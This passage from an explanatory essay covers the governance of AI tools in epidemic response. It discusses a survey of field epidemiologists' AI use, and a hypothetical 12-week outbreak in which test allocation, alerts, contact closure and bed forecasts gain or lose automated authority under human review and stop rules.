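4. Use it in the emergency, with officials keeping the final authority.
5. Compare its predictions with outcomes and adjust it.
6. Evaluate afterwards what helped, what failed and what to change.

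Task allocation belongs in the first phase and silent running in the third. Stop rules and fallbacks must be ready before the fourth. The framework is a proposal, and Campbell acknowledges that formal governance often fails to improve outcomes when staff skills and data are poor.

Campbell also insists that AI should be "never an autonomous decision-maker", which would rule out automatic test allocation. That principle suits the decisions that reach governors, which are the paper's main subject. It doesn't suit border tests, because there are too many for anyone to review one by one.

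Training in AI lags behind its use. Smith, Girin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, surveyed the 220 fellows in the Canadian, American and European advanced field epidemiology programmes, who investigate outbreaks for public health agencies as part of their training. Of the 105 who replied, 66% used AI at work but only 20% had received any training in it. Just under half knew that their institution had an AI policy, and 42% were unsure whether one existed.

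Of the AI users, 91% relied on it to fix errors in computer code, so most of this use was far from automatic decision-making. The survey dates from late 2024, so it probably understates current use. Training material has begun to appear, including CDC's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)* (2026). Drills with planted errors would be especially useful for officials who will supervise a system. The drills would give staff practice and measure q, which would show whether automation bias is making their review ineffective.

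### An illustrative outbreak over 12 weeks

This hypothetical example uses invented figures to show how the safeguards could work together. A new respiratory virus reaches a region where mobile teams can run 1,000 tests a day. The health department already has the software and has practised with it, but has no data on this disease.

| Task | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to test | Teams test at random while the system runs silently | The system assigns 800 tests and teams give 200 at random | The same, if officials renew permission each month |
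| Outbreak alerts | The system alerts only the epidemiologist on duty | It also alerts hospitals, and the epidemiologist can withdraw an alert | The same |
| Following up contacts | Officers decide whom to call | The system suggests an order for the calls | The system closes the lowest-risk cases, but officers sign every quarantine order |
| Hospital beds | Managers see forecast ranges marked as unvalidated | The same | The system recommends a weekly plan |
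| Limits on gatherings | Ministers agree a trigger rule based on admissions | The rule starts the limits if admissions cross the threshold | The rule expires at the end of the week unless ministers renew it |

The system gains authority over test allocation first because evidence of its performance arrives quickly. By the end of week 3, the teams have given 21,000 random tests and found 63 infections. Of these, 32 are among the fifth of people the system ranked highest, compared with about 13 expected by chance. If the ranking stays this accurate and prevalence doesn't change, using it to assign 800 tests a day will raise the daily total from three infections to nearly seven. The other 200 tests remain random so that the teams can keep checking the ranking.

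Bed forecasts take longer to check. If the department issues a two-week forecast at the start of each week, it can score only two by the start of week 4. By week 12 it can score ten, and nine of the outcomes have fallen inside the 90% ranges, including the outcomes from the weeks of fastest growth. This evidence is still modest, enough to support a recommendation that managers can reject but not automatic transfers of patients.

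The system may close a contact's case only when the chance of infection is below 0.5%. To test whether it meets this limit, officers follow a random sample of 3,000 contacts whose cases the system would have closed, and find six infections, or 0.2%. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4%, so the department lets the system close such cases.

Later in week 12, laboratories find a new variant in 20% of samples, and doctors report that it makes people sicker. This triggers a stop rule that officials set in week 1. Managers go back to treating the bed forecasts as unvalidated, and officers review the contacts whose cases the system had been closing. Test allocation continues because test results come back within two days, but teams now assign 500 of the 1,000 tests at random to find out quickly whether the ranking still works. Each model returns to its earlier role only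 after it passes its original check on new data.

### When there is no time for safeguards

All this requires staff and time that may be scarce in an emergency. Campbell accepts that leaders rarely have the time and resources to plan ahead. Austin had a university team that checked its model every week, but most health departments have no such team. The illustrative department also has to use 200 tests a day for random selection and assign officers to review contacts when it is short of both tests and officers.

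Some safeguards need little work during an emergency. Software can enforce caps and expiry dates, and silent running mostly requires storage for the output. A national agency could write the stop rules and run the drills for many local departments. But all of this has to be prepared beforehand, and someone still has to respond when a stop rule suspends the system at night.

An agency without enough staff to hear appeals should give its software less power over the public. It might still automate a good deal, because the alternative may be no service at all. If ten officers can call only 200 of the day's 2,000 contacts, texting the other 1,800 to offer a test will probably do more good than not contacting them. The same system should not send quarantine orders, because the ten officers would all be busy making calls, leaving nobody to hear appeals.
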